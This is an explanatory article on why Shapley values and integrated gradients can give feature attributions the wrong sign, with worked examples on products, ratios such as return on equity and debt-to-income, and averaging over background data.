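# When feature attributions have the wrong sign: products, ratios and the limits of additive credit

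## How additive attributions are computed and what their signs mean

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single output of a predictive model. It gives each feature (an input variable such as income or age) a signed number, called its attribution. In the best-known methods, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. Developers use attributions to debug models. Researchers have also proposed them as explanations for people outside the development team, such as a rejected loan applicant or a doctor deciding whether to trust a predicted diagnosis.

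The sign of a feature's attribution can differ from the direction in which the feature pushed the output, even in a very small model. Suppose a model computes a shop's monthly profit as units sold times margin per unit. In the reference month the shop sold 100 units at a loss of £3 each, for a profit of −£300. This month it sold 200 units at a margin of £1, for a profit of £200. The two standard methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, both split the £500 improvement into +£600 for the margin and −£100 for units sold. But if the shop had sold only 100 units at this month's margin, it would have made £100 instead of £200, so the extra units added £100 to profit even though their attribution is −£100.

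There is no slip in the arithmetic. The minus sign follows from the definitions, so those come first.

### What stands in for an absent feature

Here, a model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number, such as a credit score, a probability of disease, or a neural network's score for one class. To work out what a feature contributed, we need the model's output without it, but most models cannot run with a missing input, so we have to replace the feature's value with something else.

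The simplest way to fill in absent features is to take their values from a baseline, a single reference input $x'$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by noting that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They use an all-black image as the baseline for an image classifier and a vector of zeros for a text model. Tabular data rarely have such an obvious blank; it is unclear, for example, what a neutral age would be. A common alternative is to average over background data, a set of reference inputs that is often a sample of the training data.

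The choice of baseline changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Neither answer is an error, because the model and prediction are the same in both cases and only the comparison differs.

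### Shapley values and SHAP

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. In the version for models, the features are the members. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and all others have stand-in values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

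where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ switches from its reference value to its actual value after the features in $S$ have already switched. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the recipe is: start from the reference, switch the features one at a time in some order, note how much the output moves when $i$ switches, and average over all orders.

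In the shop example, the two inputs can switch in only two orders. If units sold switch first, the margin is still −£3, and going from 100 to 200 units moves profit from −£300 to −£600, a change of −£300. If they switch second, the margin is already £1 and the change is +£100. The average for units sold is −£100. Switching the margin changes profit by +£400 if it goes first and +£800 if it goes second, an average of +£600.

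The first-entry effect is the change in output when a feature takes its actual value while all the others are at their reference values. For units sold, it is −£300. The removal effect is the actual output minus the output with only this feature reset to its reference value. For units sold, it is +£100. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects. With more features, it also includes the feature's effects when only some of the others have switched to their actual values.

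What remains open is how to compute $v(S)$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out the options side by side. Baseline Shapley uses a single reference input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

The background-averaged version draws the reference input from a distribution $D$, in practice the background data, and takes the mean:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\, f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

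This is the same as computing baseline Shapley values against every background row and averaging the results. If we add a second month to the shop's background, with 100 units sold at a margin of £2, the attribution to units sold is +£150 against that month alone and +£25 averaged over both months. The attribution has changed from negative to positive, although the removal effect is +£100 against either month.

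The background-averaged version is the core of SHAP, the family of Shapley-value explanations that Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their formal definition differs slightly in that it sets $v(S)$ to the expected output *given* the values of the features in $S$, so the stand-ins are values that tend to occur together with the known ones. To make this computable, they assumed that the features are independent, which makes the two definitions coincide. On real data, the definitions usually differ. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the version without conditioning, called interventional SHAP, is the common one and the one in the Python package `shap`. "SHAP" with no further label is best read as interventional SHAP, and the other version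 is best called "conditional SHAP".

Shapley's formula is the only one under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. Defenders of Shapley values often cite this uniqueness theorem, but it applies only once $v$ is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi object that different choices of $v$ give very different Shapley values for the same prediction, so the theorem settles much less than people have assumed.

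### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed their method for neural networks, where slopes are cheap to compute. It moves all the features together, in a straight line from baseline to input, and adds up each feature's slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

This is the change in the feature times the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line. In the shop, the slope of profit with respect to units sold is the margin. The margin rises steadily from −£3 to +£1 along the line, so its average is −£1, and 100 extra units times −£1 gives −£100 again.

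Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input, so the output has a non-zero slope only with respect to that feature. Shapley values assign ½ to each, because the output changes only when the second feature is switched to its input value, and each feature is switched second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

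### Completeness and its price

Both methods satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

with the average output over the background data in place of $f(x')$ for SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness; Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and game theorists efficiency. A set of attributions that has it is an additive attribution. For Shapley values the reason is bookkeeping. In any one order the steps lead from the reference output to the actual output with no gaps, so they sum to the difference, and so does their average. For integrated gradients it is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the line.

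Requiring attributions to add up to the quantity being explained is appealing when the number itself matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data, where a customer could reasonably expect an itemised bill to match the total. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and include the requirement in the definition of the attribution problem.

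Reporting each feature's removal effect would get the sign right for this month's shop, but the effects would not add up to the change in profit. They are +£100 for units sold and +£800 for the margin, £900 in all, when profit rose by only £500. The first-entry effects are −£300 and +£400, which sum to £100. Each total is wrong by £400 because of the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both features move. Removal effects count it twice and first-entry effects leave it out. An additive attribution has to count it exactly once, so it must divide the £400 between the two features. Shapley values give half to each, so units sold gets −£300 + £200 = −£100 and the margin gets +£400 + £200 = +£600.

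### Four things a minus sign could mean

Interaction is not needed for a sign to mislead. Take a credit score equal to 2 × income, and an applicant with an income of 30 where the average is 50 (both in thousands). Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so income gets 2 × (30 − 50) = −40. (Their corollary prints the model's intercept as the reference output. For the shares to add up it has to be the average score, here 100, which with the −40 gives the applicant's actual 60.)

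The −40 is accurate because this applicant's income puts their score 40 points below that of someone with an average income. The minus sign reflects that comparison. It does not mean that income hurts the score or that earning less might help, since every extra thousand in income adds two points.

So at least four quantities are in play when someone looks at a sign, and they can differ:

| | What it measures | Units sold, in the shop | Income, in the linear score |
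|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | the feature's signed share of the gap to the reference output | −£100 | −40 |
| Removal effect | actual output minus the output with only this feature reset | +£100 | −40 |
| Local slope | how the output moves if the feature rises slightly | +£1 per unit | +2 per thousand |
| Position | whether the value lies above or below its reference | above | below |

A feature's position, meaning whether its value is above or below average, is easy to confuse with its attribution, whose sign also depends on the feature's weight. For income the two signs match because the weight is positive. For debt they differ if the score includes the term −3 × debt. An applicant who owes 10 against an average of 20 has below-average debt, but the attribution is positive, −3 × (10 − 20) = +30.

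The local slope and the attribution can differ even more. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, against a baseline of 0, the slope is zero and the attribution is 1. They consider this a defect of using raw slopes as attributions, and they are right if the aim is to account for the difference in output from the baseline. But zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know what a small change to the current input would do. Shapley values are even less related to slopes, because they depend on the output at mixtures of actual and reference values and not on how the model behaves close to the input. For this reason, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) concludes that they are unrelated to the gradient and do not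 approximate the model locally.

The removal effect is the fairest of the three possible measures for judging an attribution. It uses the same reference values as the attribution, so the two can't disagree because of a different reference, and it keeps every other feature at its actual value, so it concerns the case at hand. For background data, the removal effect is also an average over the reference rows. An attribution is *sign-inconsistent* if its sign is opposite to that of the feature's removal effect. The −£100 for units sold is sign-inconsistent, but the −40 for income is not.

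The −£100 is defensible as an average. The Shapley value gives half the weight to the old margin of −£3, at which the shop loses money on every sale and selling more units would have deepened the loss. But the person reading the explanation is asking about a month in which sales are not loss-making.

### Why it takes an interaction

A model is additive if it is a sum of functions of one feature each:

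$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The individual functions can have any shape. Switching feature $i$ from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ leaves every other term unchanged, so the output changes by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, whatever values the other features have and whatever order they switch in. The first-entry effect, the removal effect and the Shapley value, which is an average of these identical changes, are therefore all equal. Averaging over background data preserves the equality. Integrated gradients give the same number because the slope in feature $i$ depends only on that feature's value and integrates to $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ along the path. Since these attributions equal the removal effect, they cannot have the opposite sign.

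Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP also recovers each term of an additive model, up to a constant, even when the features are strongly dependent on one another. Günther and colleagues add the converse, that if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive. They also consider it unrealistic to expect models used in practice to be additive.

The argument works feature by feature. If income enters a model through a term of its own, its attribution is sign-consistent even when age and debt interact elsewhere in the formula. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, make this exact by splitting the output into a piece $m(T)$ for each group of features $T$, the part that the group produces jointly and no smaller group within it does. For feature $i$,

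$$\text{first-entry effect} = m(i), \qquad \phi_i = m(i) + \sum_{T} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}, \qquad \text{removal effect} = m(i) + \sum_{T} m(T),$$

where the sums run over all groups of two or more features that include $i$. The three quantities differ only in how much of the interaction they take in: none, an equal share, or all of it.

Interactions in real models can be large enough to reverse a sign. Fumagalli and colleagues applied a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews to the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the score on its own, so its first-entry effect is negative. But its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" raise the score enough to make both its Shapley value and its removal effect positive, so the attribution is still sign-consistent.

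A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, shows the same thing for individual orders, using a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, age raises the predicted chance of survival in every order sampled. Fare and class raise it in some orders and lower it in others, which the chapter explains by an interaction between the two. For a 47-year-old man in the same class, fare has a median contribution of −0.009 over 25 random orders and a mean of +0.002. The explanation reports the mean, so fare appears with a plus sign. In an additive model, each feature's contribution is the same in every order, so a spread like this is direct evidence of interaction, but a plain list of SHAP values does not show it.

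Conditional SHAP falls outside the argument. Its stand-in values change with the known features, so correlations in the data can give a feature the wrong sign even when the model has no interactions. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the additive model $100x + y$, with three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives $y$ about −7.9, although increasing $y$ always raises the output. Learning that $y$ is 1 makes it less likely that $x$ is 1, which lowers the expected output, and conditional SHAP attributes that drop to $y$. Interventional SHAP gives $y$ +⅓.

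Interaction is necessary for a sign-inconsistent attribution but does not guarantee one. The product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) against a baseline of zeros is pure interaction, yet each feature gets +½, which is smaller than its removal effect of +1 but has the same sign. With a single baseline, a sign flip is impossible for a feature if raising it never lowers the model's output. With two features, a flip occurs only if the first-entry effect opposes the removal effect and is larger in magnitude, as with the −£300 and +£100 in the shop example.

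## A product of two inputs

The shop's profit is units times margin, and a product like this is about the simplest model in which an attribution can take the wrong sign. Products also appear inside larger models. For example, a cholesterol regression in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) has 14 terms for single inputs and 85 for products of two inputs. Here the whole model is one product, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, −2).

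Each feature can be at its baseline or its actual value, which makes four outputs:

| | Feature 2 at baseline (−2) | Feature 2 at actual value (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at baseline (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 at actual value (1) | −2 | 1 |

If feature 1 switches first, feature 2 is still −2 and the output falls from 0 to −2. If feature 1 switches second, feature 2 is already 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of these two changes, −0.5. Feature 2 has no effect when it switches first, because feature 1 is still 0. When it switches second, the output rises from −2 to 1, a change of +3, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the output and the reference output.

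Integrated gradients give the same pair. The line from baseline to input runs through the points $(\alpha, -2 + 3\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope of a product with respect to one feature is the value of the other, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 (-2 + 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = -2 + \tfrac{3}{2} = -0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1 + 2)\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1.5.$$

Feature 2 is negative for the first two thirds of that line, and there a rise in feature 1 lowers the output.

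Every other measure of feature 1 is positive. Its value is above its baseline, its local slope is +1, and its removal effect is +1, because resetting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The minus sign comes entirely from the −2 in the table, which is the output at (1, −2), where feature 1 has its actual value and feature 2 has its baseline value.

### When the sign flips

As in the shop, the Shapley value with two features is the mean of the first-entry effect (the first bracket) and the removal effect (the second):

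$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, x_2) - f(x'_1, x_2)\bigr].$$

The attribution is the mean of the first-entry effect and the removal effect. When these have opposite signs and the first-entry effect is larger in magnitude, the attribution has the opposite sign to the removal effect.

For a product, the brackets are $(x_1 - x'_1)\,x'_2$ and $(x_1 - x'_1)\,x_2$, which gives

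$$\phi_1 = \frac{(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 + x'_2)}{2}.$$

The removal effect multiplies the change in feature 1 by the actual value of feature 2, while the attribution multiplies it by the average of feature 2's actual and baseline values. Their signs differ only if feature 2's actual and baseline values lie on opposite sides of zero and the baseline is further from zero. In the example, the actual value is 1 and the baseline is −2. If the baseline were −1, the attribution to feature 1 would be 0, and if it were −0.5, the attribution would be +0.25. How far feature 1 has moved from its baseline affects the size of the attribution but not whether its sign is right.

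A product of positive inputs, such as price times quantity, therefore cannot produce a flip against a single positive baseline. The average of two positive numbers is positive, so the attribution and the removal effect both have the same sign as $x_1 - x'_1$. A baseline of 0 for feature 2 also prevents a flip, since the attribution is then half the removal effect.

The averaging rule also holds in models with many features if the features interact only in pairs. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (Hu and Wang, 2023) proves that the Shapley value in these models is the mean of the first-entry and removal effects, both for a single baseline and for background data. The paper's aim is faster computation, and the formula needs only four evaluations per feature, however many features there are. The rule fails once three features interact. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1,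 1) against a baseline of zeros, the first-entry effect is 0 and the removal effect is 1, but the Shapley value is ⅓.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that integrated gradients and Shapley values both split a term $x_1 x_2$ in half when the baseline is zero. But for $x_1^2 x_2$, integrated gradients give ⅔ of the term to feature 1 and ⅓ to feature 2, in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values still give half to each.

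### Background data and covariance

With background data, a feature that raises a product can get a negative attribution even when both inputs are positive. Suppose the two features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in the background data and covariance $c$, the average product of their deviations from those means. The covariance is positive when high values of one feature tend to go with high values of the other.

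While both features are absent, interventional SHAP takes both stand-in values from the same background row, so the average product includes the covariance. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for models built from products, likewise averages over the joint distribution of the absent features. Once feature 1 takes its actual value, only feature 2 still varies, and the covariance drops out:

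$$v(\varnothing) = \mu_1\mu_2 + c, \qquad v(\{1\}) = x_1\mu_2, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \mu_1 x_2, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1 x_2.$$

The first-entry effect of feature 1 is therefore $(x_1 - \mu_1)\mu_2 - c$, and its removal effect is $(x_1 - \mu_1)x_2$. Their mean is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 + \mu_2) - c\bigr].$$

The same expression follows from a theorem about regressions with any number of pairwise products in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models*. If the covariance is zero, the formula reduces to the one for a single baseline, with the means as the baseline values. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this more generally, for independent features in any model that is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

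If both means are 10, the covariance is 9 and the input is (10.4, 10), the output is 104 and the average output is 100 + 9 = 109. Switching feature 1 first takes the average from 109 to 10.4 × 10 = 104, a change of −5. Switching it second takes the output from 10 × 10 = 100 to 104, a change of +4. Feature 1's attribution is the average of these changes, −0.5, even though its removal effect is +4 and raising it always raises the product when the inputs are positive. Feature 2 is at its mean. Its first-entry effect is −9 and its removal effect is 0, so its attribution is −4.5. The two attributions add up to −5, the difference between the output and the average output.

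Since no single row of positive values can cause a flip, the averaging must be responsible. A background of just two rows, (7, 7) and (13, 13), has the same means and covariance:

| Background row | Attribution to feature 1 | Removal effect of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 3.4 × 8.5 = +28.9 | 3.4 × 10 = +34 |
| (13, 13) | −2.6 × 11.5 = −29.9 | −2.6 × 10 = −26 |
| Average | −0.5 | +4 |

The attributions for both rows have the right sign. But each attribution multiplies the difference in feature 1 by the average of 10 and the row's value of feature 2. The row with the higher value of feature 1 also has the higher value of feature 2, so its negative difference is multiplied by 11.5, while the other row's difference is multiplied by 8.5. The removal effect multiplies both differences by 10. Integrated gradients agree with the Shapley value on each row, so their average over the two rows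 is also −0.5.

With feature 2 at 10, the sign is wrong only for values of feature 1 between 10 and 10.45. This band is narrow compared with the spread of the background values, which lie three units either side of the mean. A larger covariance widens it. A negative covariance puts the band just below the mean, where feature 1 lowers the output but gets a positive attribution. Outside the band the sign is right, but the covariance still shifts the attribution by 4.5.

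A different way of dividing the gap would not always help. If feature 2 rises slightly, to 10.1, the output becomes 105.04 and both features have positive removal effects, +4.04 and +1.04. But the output is still 3.96 below the average of 109, so any additive attribution against that reference must give at least one feature a negative number. SHAP gives both negative numbers, −0.48 and −3.48. The problem is the reference output. High values go together in the background, so the average product (109) exceeds the product of the averages (100), and an input slightly above average on both features can still have a below-average output.

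### Separate and joint parts

In the first example, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, −2), switching feature 1 alone changes the output by −2 and switching feature 2 alone changes it by 0. Switching both changes it by +1, so the joint part (the interaction) is 1 − (−2) − 0 = +3, and each feature gets half:

$$\phi_1 = -2 + \tfrac{3}{2} = -0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = 0 + \tfrac{3}{2} = 1.5.$$

The removal effect of feature 1 includes the whole joint part, −2 + 3 = +1.

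The sign of feature 1's attribution depends on the choice to split the joint part evenly. For Shapley values, the even split follows from the requirement that interchangeable members get equal shares. Deng and colleagues propose a looser standard for a correct assignment, under which the joint part must go only to the features that produce it and the shares must add up to the whole. If feature 1 receives a fraction $w$ of the joint part, its attribution is $-2 + 3w$, which is positive when $w$ exceeds ⅔. The total is 1 for any $w$, so completeness does not determine the sign.

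Halving also hides whether there was a joint part at all. Compare the product with the additive model

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 1 - 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

Like the product, $g$ outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, −2), and its attributions are also −0.5 and 1.5. But resetting feature 1 to 0 lowers the product from 1 to 0 and raises $g$ from 1 to 1.5. Someone who sees only the two outputs and the two attributions can't tell which model they have, or whether feature 1 raised or lowered the output.

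Attributions can be wrong in size as well as sign. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. Each feature gets an attribution of 1, but resetting feature 2 or feature 3 lowers the output by 2, while resetting feature 1 lowers it by only 1. Features 2 and 3 are each credited with only half of the 2 that their product term contributes.

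A feature that affects the output can even get an attribution of zero. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, study $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with features that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the separate part for feature 1 is +0.4 and its half of the joint part is −0.4, so its attribution is 0. Its removal effect is −0.4, because that includes the whole joint part of −0.8. Hiabu and colleagues call the zero "quite misleading" and conclude that when features are correlated, an explanation of a single prediction is meaningful only if it lists every interaction. Methods that report the joint part separately, such as the SHAP interaction values in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), would show the cancellation.

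"Meaningful" may be the wrong standard, because the numbers do have an exact meaning. Like attributions against different baselines, they "answer different comparison questions", as Sarpong and Commey put it. Suppose feature 1 moves from 0 to 1, and feature 2 is equally likely to be still at −2 or already at 1. Then −0.5 is the correct average change in the output.

The shop's owner may want that average if one manager was responsible for sales and another for margins, and both made their changes during the same month. The owner may then have no reason to credit either manager with acting first, and averaging over the two orders treats them alike. But if the extra sales came first, the owner would want the figure for that order, −£300.

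The average is less suitable for explaining why the model produced this output for this input. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a cooperative game calls for dividing the payoff among the players, whereas people who examine a predictive model want to know how the players affect the payoff. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise separate mathematical objections to this use of Shapley values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

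Correlated features add to the problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that if two features are always equal in the data, mixing actual and reference values produces inputs that never occur. The two features are equal in both rows of the background above, (7, 7) and (13, 13), but the −0.5 depends on the model's output at points such as (10.4, 13).

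## Ratios: profit over equity and debt over income

Dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal, so a ratio $n/d$ is the product of $n$ and $1/d$. The two-feature rule for products therefore carries over, with $1/d$ as the second input. Against a single baseline with numerator $n'$ and denominator $d'$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(n - n')\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{d'}\right), \qquad \phi_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(n + n')\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{d'}\right).$$

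The removal effects are $(n - n')/d$ for the numerator and $n\,(1/d - 1/d')$ for the denominator.

If all four numbers are positive, neither attribution can have the wrong sign, because each attribution and its removal effect are positive multiples of the same difference, as with a product of positive inputs. Integrated gradients can't have the wrong sign either, because everywhere on the line from baseline to input, raising the numerator raises the ratio and raising the denominator lowers it. *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing* (Chen and Gao, 2024) states the general version of this result for monotone models.

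Between 1929 and 1933, during the Great Depression, US household debt rose sharply relative to GDP even though the amount households owed fell. *Fisher Dynamics in Household Debt* (Mason and Jayadev, 2012) shows that the whole increase came from the fall in GDP. With 1929 as the baseline, the attributions are correctly negative for debt and positive for GDP.

An attribution for a bare ratio can have the wrong sign only if a value has changed sign since the baseline or the attribution is averaged over several background rows.

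### A firm that makes a loss

Return on equity is a company's profit after tax divided by its shareholders' equity, the capital that belongs to its owners. Take a firm with a profit of −10 and equity of 100, and compare it with a reference firm that has a profit of 30 and equity of 50. The returns are −10% and 60%, a gap of −0.7. Mixing the two firms' values gives two more outputs:

| | Equity 50 (reference) | Equity 100 (actual) |
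|---|---|---|
| Profit 30 (reference) | 60% | 30% |
| Profit −10 (actual) | −20% | −10% |

If equity switches first, the return falls from 60% to 30%, because the firm is still profitable and now spreads its profit over more equity. If equity switches second, the return rises from −20% to −10%, because a loss of 10 is a smaller fraction of 100 than of 50. Equity's attribution is the average of these two changes, −0.3 and +0.1, which is −0.1. Profit changes the return by −0.8 if it switches first and by −0.4 if it switches second, so its attribution is −0.6.

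The −0.1 for equity is sign-inconsistent, because at this firm the larger equity raises the ratio. A manager who responded to the minus sign by cutting equity back to 50 would double the loss as a percentage of equity.

Writing $p$ for profit and $e$ for equity, the attribution to equity is

$$\phi_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + p')\left(\frac{1}{e} - \frac{1}{e'}\right),$$

and the removal effect has $p$ in place of $\tfrac{1}{2}(p + p')$. With positive equity at both firms, the signs differ when one firm makes a profit, the other makes a loss, and the reference firm's figure is the larger in magnitude. So against a reference profit of 30, every loss smaller than 30 produces a flip and every larger loss does not. The flip also happens in reverse: if a firm with a small profit has more equity than a reference firm with a large loss, equity gets a positive attribution although it lowers the return.

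For products, integrated gradients and Shapley values always agree, but for ratios they can differ even in sign. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, derive a closed form for integrated gradients of a ratio. With one numerator and one denominator, the numerator's share is

$$\mathrm{IG}_n = \frac{n - n'}{d - d'}\,\ln\frac{d}{d'},$$

and the denominator gets the rest of the gap. For the firm this gives about −0.555 for profit and −0.145 for equity, so the sign for equity is again wrong.

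If the loss is 40 instead of 10, the Shapley value of equity becomes +0.05, which has the same sign as its removal effect of +0.4, but integrated gradients still give −0.03. The slope of the ratio with respect to equity is $-p/e^2$, which is steepest where equity is small. Equity is small near the reference end of the line, where profit is still positive, so integrated gradients give that part of the line more weight than its length alone would. With these equity figures, they give the correct sign only for losses above about 47.7.

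Equity can also be negative, when a company owes more than it owns, and then the attribution to *profit* can change sign. Suppose a firm has a profit of 20 and equity of 100, a return of 20%, and the reference firm has a profit of 10 and equity of −50, a return of −20%. The extra 10 of profit adds 0.1 to the return at the actual equity but subtracts 0.2 at the reference equity, so the average attribution to profit is −0.05. Integrated gradients are undefined here because the line between the two firms crosses zero equity, where the ratio is undefined.

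### Whether a higher return on equity is good news

The firm loses 10 whether its equity is 50 or 100, so a return of −10% may not be better than −20%. Investors have debated the same issue with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's return in excess of a safe investment by the standard deviation of that excess return, a measure of risk. If two funds have the same negative excess return, the riskier one gets a less negative ratio and so appears to have done better.

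Israelsen (2005) argues in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio* that the denominator must be modified when excess returns are negative for the ratio to rank funds correctly. CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) gives the denominator an exponent of +1 when the excess return is positive and −1 when it is negative, so a negative excess return is multiplied by the risk instead of divided by it.

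William Sharpe, after whom the ratio is named, replies in *Morningstar's Performance Measures* that the behaviour "is not a paradox". He considers an investor who has chosen a level of risk and can mix a fund with Treasury bills. The investor would have reached that level with only two thirds of the money in the riskier fund and the rest in bills, and would have broken even. Putting everything in the less risky fund would have lost money, even though that fund had done better on its own.

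The equivalent for return on equity is an investor who puts a fixed sum into the firm. The investor's share of the loss on a stake of 1 is 0.1 if total equity is 100 and 0.2 if it is 50, so the higher ratio is better for that investor. The owners as a group lose the same amount either way, and they may well regret having another 50 tied up in a business that loses money.

Modifying the denominator so that losses are multiplied by equity would remove the sign flip. More equity would then lower the measure for both profitable and unprofitable firms, so equity's attribution in the example would have the right sign. But the firm's output would become −10 × 100 = −1,000, against 0.6 for the reference firm, and equity's share would be about −250. Such a measure may rank firms sensibly, but the size of the gap it gives between a profit and a loss is meaningless.

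None of this affects whether the −0.1 is sign-inconsistent, because the model's output here is the return on equity itself. If a lender's model scores firms by that return, more equity raises this firm's score, whatever its owners think of the extra equity.

### Background data with a very low income

With background data, a ratio can flip an attribution's sign even when every value is positive. US lenders usually calculate a debt-to-income ratio as monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income, as defined in CFPB's *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*. To keep the numbers simple, this example uses total debt and annual income, both in thousands.

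An applicant owes 15 and earns 10, so the ratio is 1.5. The background data consist of two people, one who owes 20 and earns 1, and one who owes 2 and earns 100. Their ratios are 20 and 0.02, with an average of 10.01. The applicant's debt is above the background average of 11, and more debt always raises the ratio. Yet interventional SHAP gives debt an attribution of −1.02:

| Background person (debt, income) | First-entry effect of debt | Removal effect of debt | Attribution to debt |
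|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 1) | −5/1 = −5 | −5/10 = −0.5 | −2.75 |
| (2, 100) | 13/100 = +0.13 | 13/10 = +1.3 | +0.715 |
| Average | −2.435 | +0.4 | −1.0175 |

The first person causes the flip. The applicant owes 5 less than this person, which lowers the ratio by only 0.5 at the applicant's income of 10 but by 5 at the first person's income of 1. The applicant owes 13 more than the second person, but this adds only 0.13 at the second person's income of 100. Neither row has the wrong sign on its own. The removal effect divides both differences by the applicant's income, while the attribution gives half the weight to dividing each difference by the background person's own income.

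Income gets the remaining −7.49 of the −8.51 gap. Its removal effect is also negative, at about −6.1. The negative sign may surprise a reader who knows that the applicant earns far less than the background average of 50.5. It is again due to the person with an income of 1, who earns much less than the applicant.

The covariance formula for products shows how wide the problem is. Write $D$ and $Y$ for the background debts and incomes, and $\delta$ and $y$ for the applicant's. Then

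$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\delta - \bar{D})\left(\frac{1}{y} + \overline{1/Y}\right) - \operatorname{cov}(D,\, 1/Y)\right],$$

where the bars are background averages. Here the covariance is 10.01 − 11 × 0.505 = 4.455, and the formula gives ½(4 × 0.605 − 4.455) = −1.0175, as before. At an income of 10, every debt between 11 and about 18.4 gets the wrong sign. The corresponding band in the product example ran only from 10 to 10.45. Reciprocals of small incomes are large, so a single poor person with a large debt can produce a big covariance.

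If the two background people swap incomes, so that the one who owes 20 earns 100 and the one who owes 2 earns 1, average debt and average income stay the same. But the covariance changes sign, and the attribution to debt becomes +3.44, while the removal effect stays at +0.4. With the original pairing, the sign flip disappears once the person who owes 20 earns more than about 5.4.

Averaging integrated gradients over the two people gives −0.47, which is smaller but still negative. A single baseline at the average debt and average income, (11, 50.5), gives +0.24. But this baseline changes the reference output from 10.01 to 11/50.5, or about 0.22, so the attributions explain a different gap.

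### Entering the ratio as a single feature

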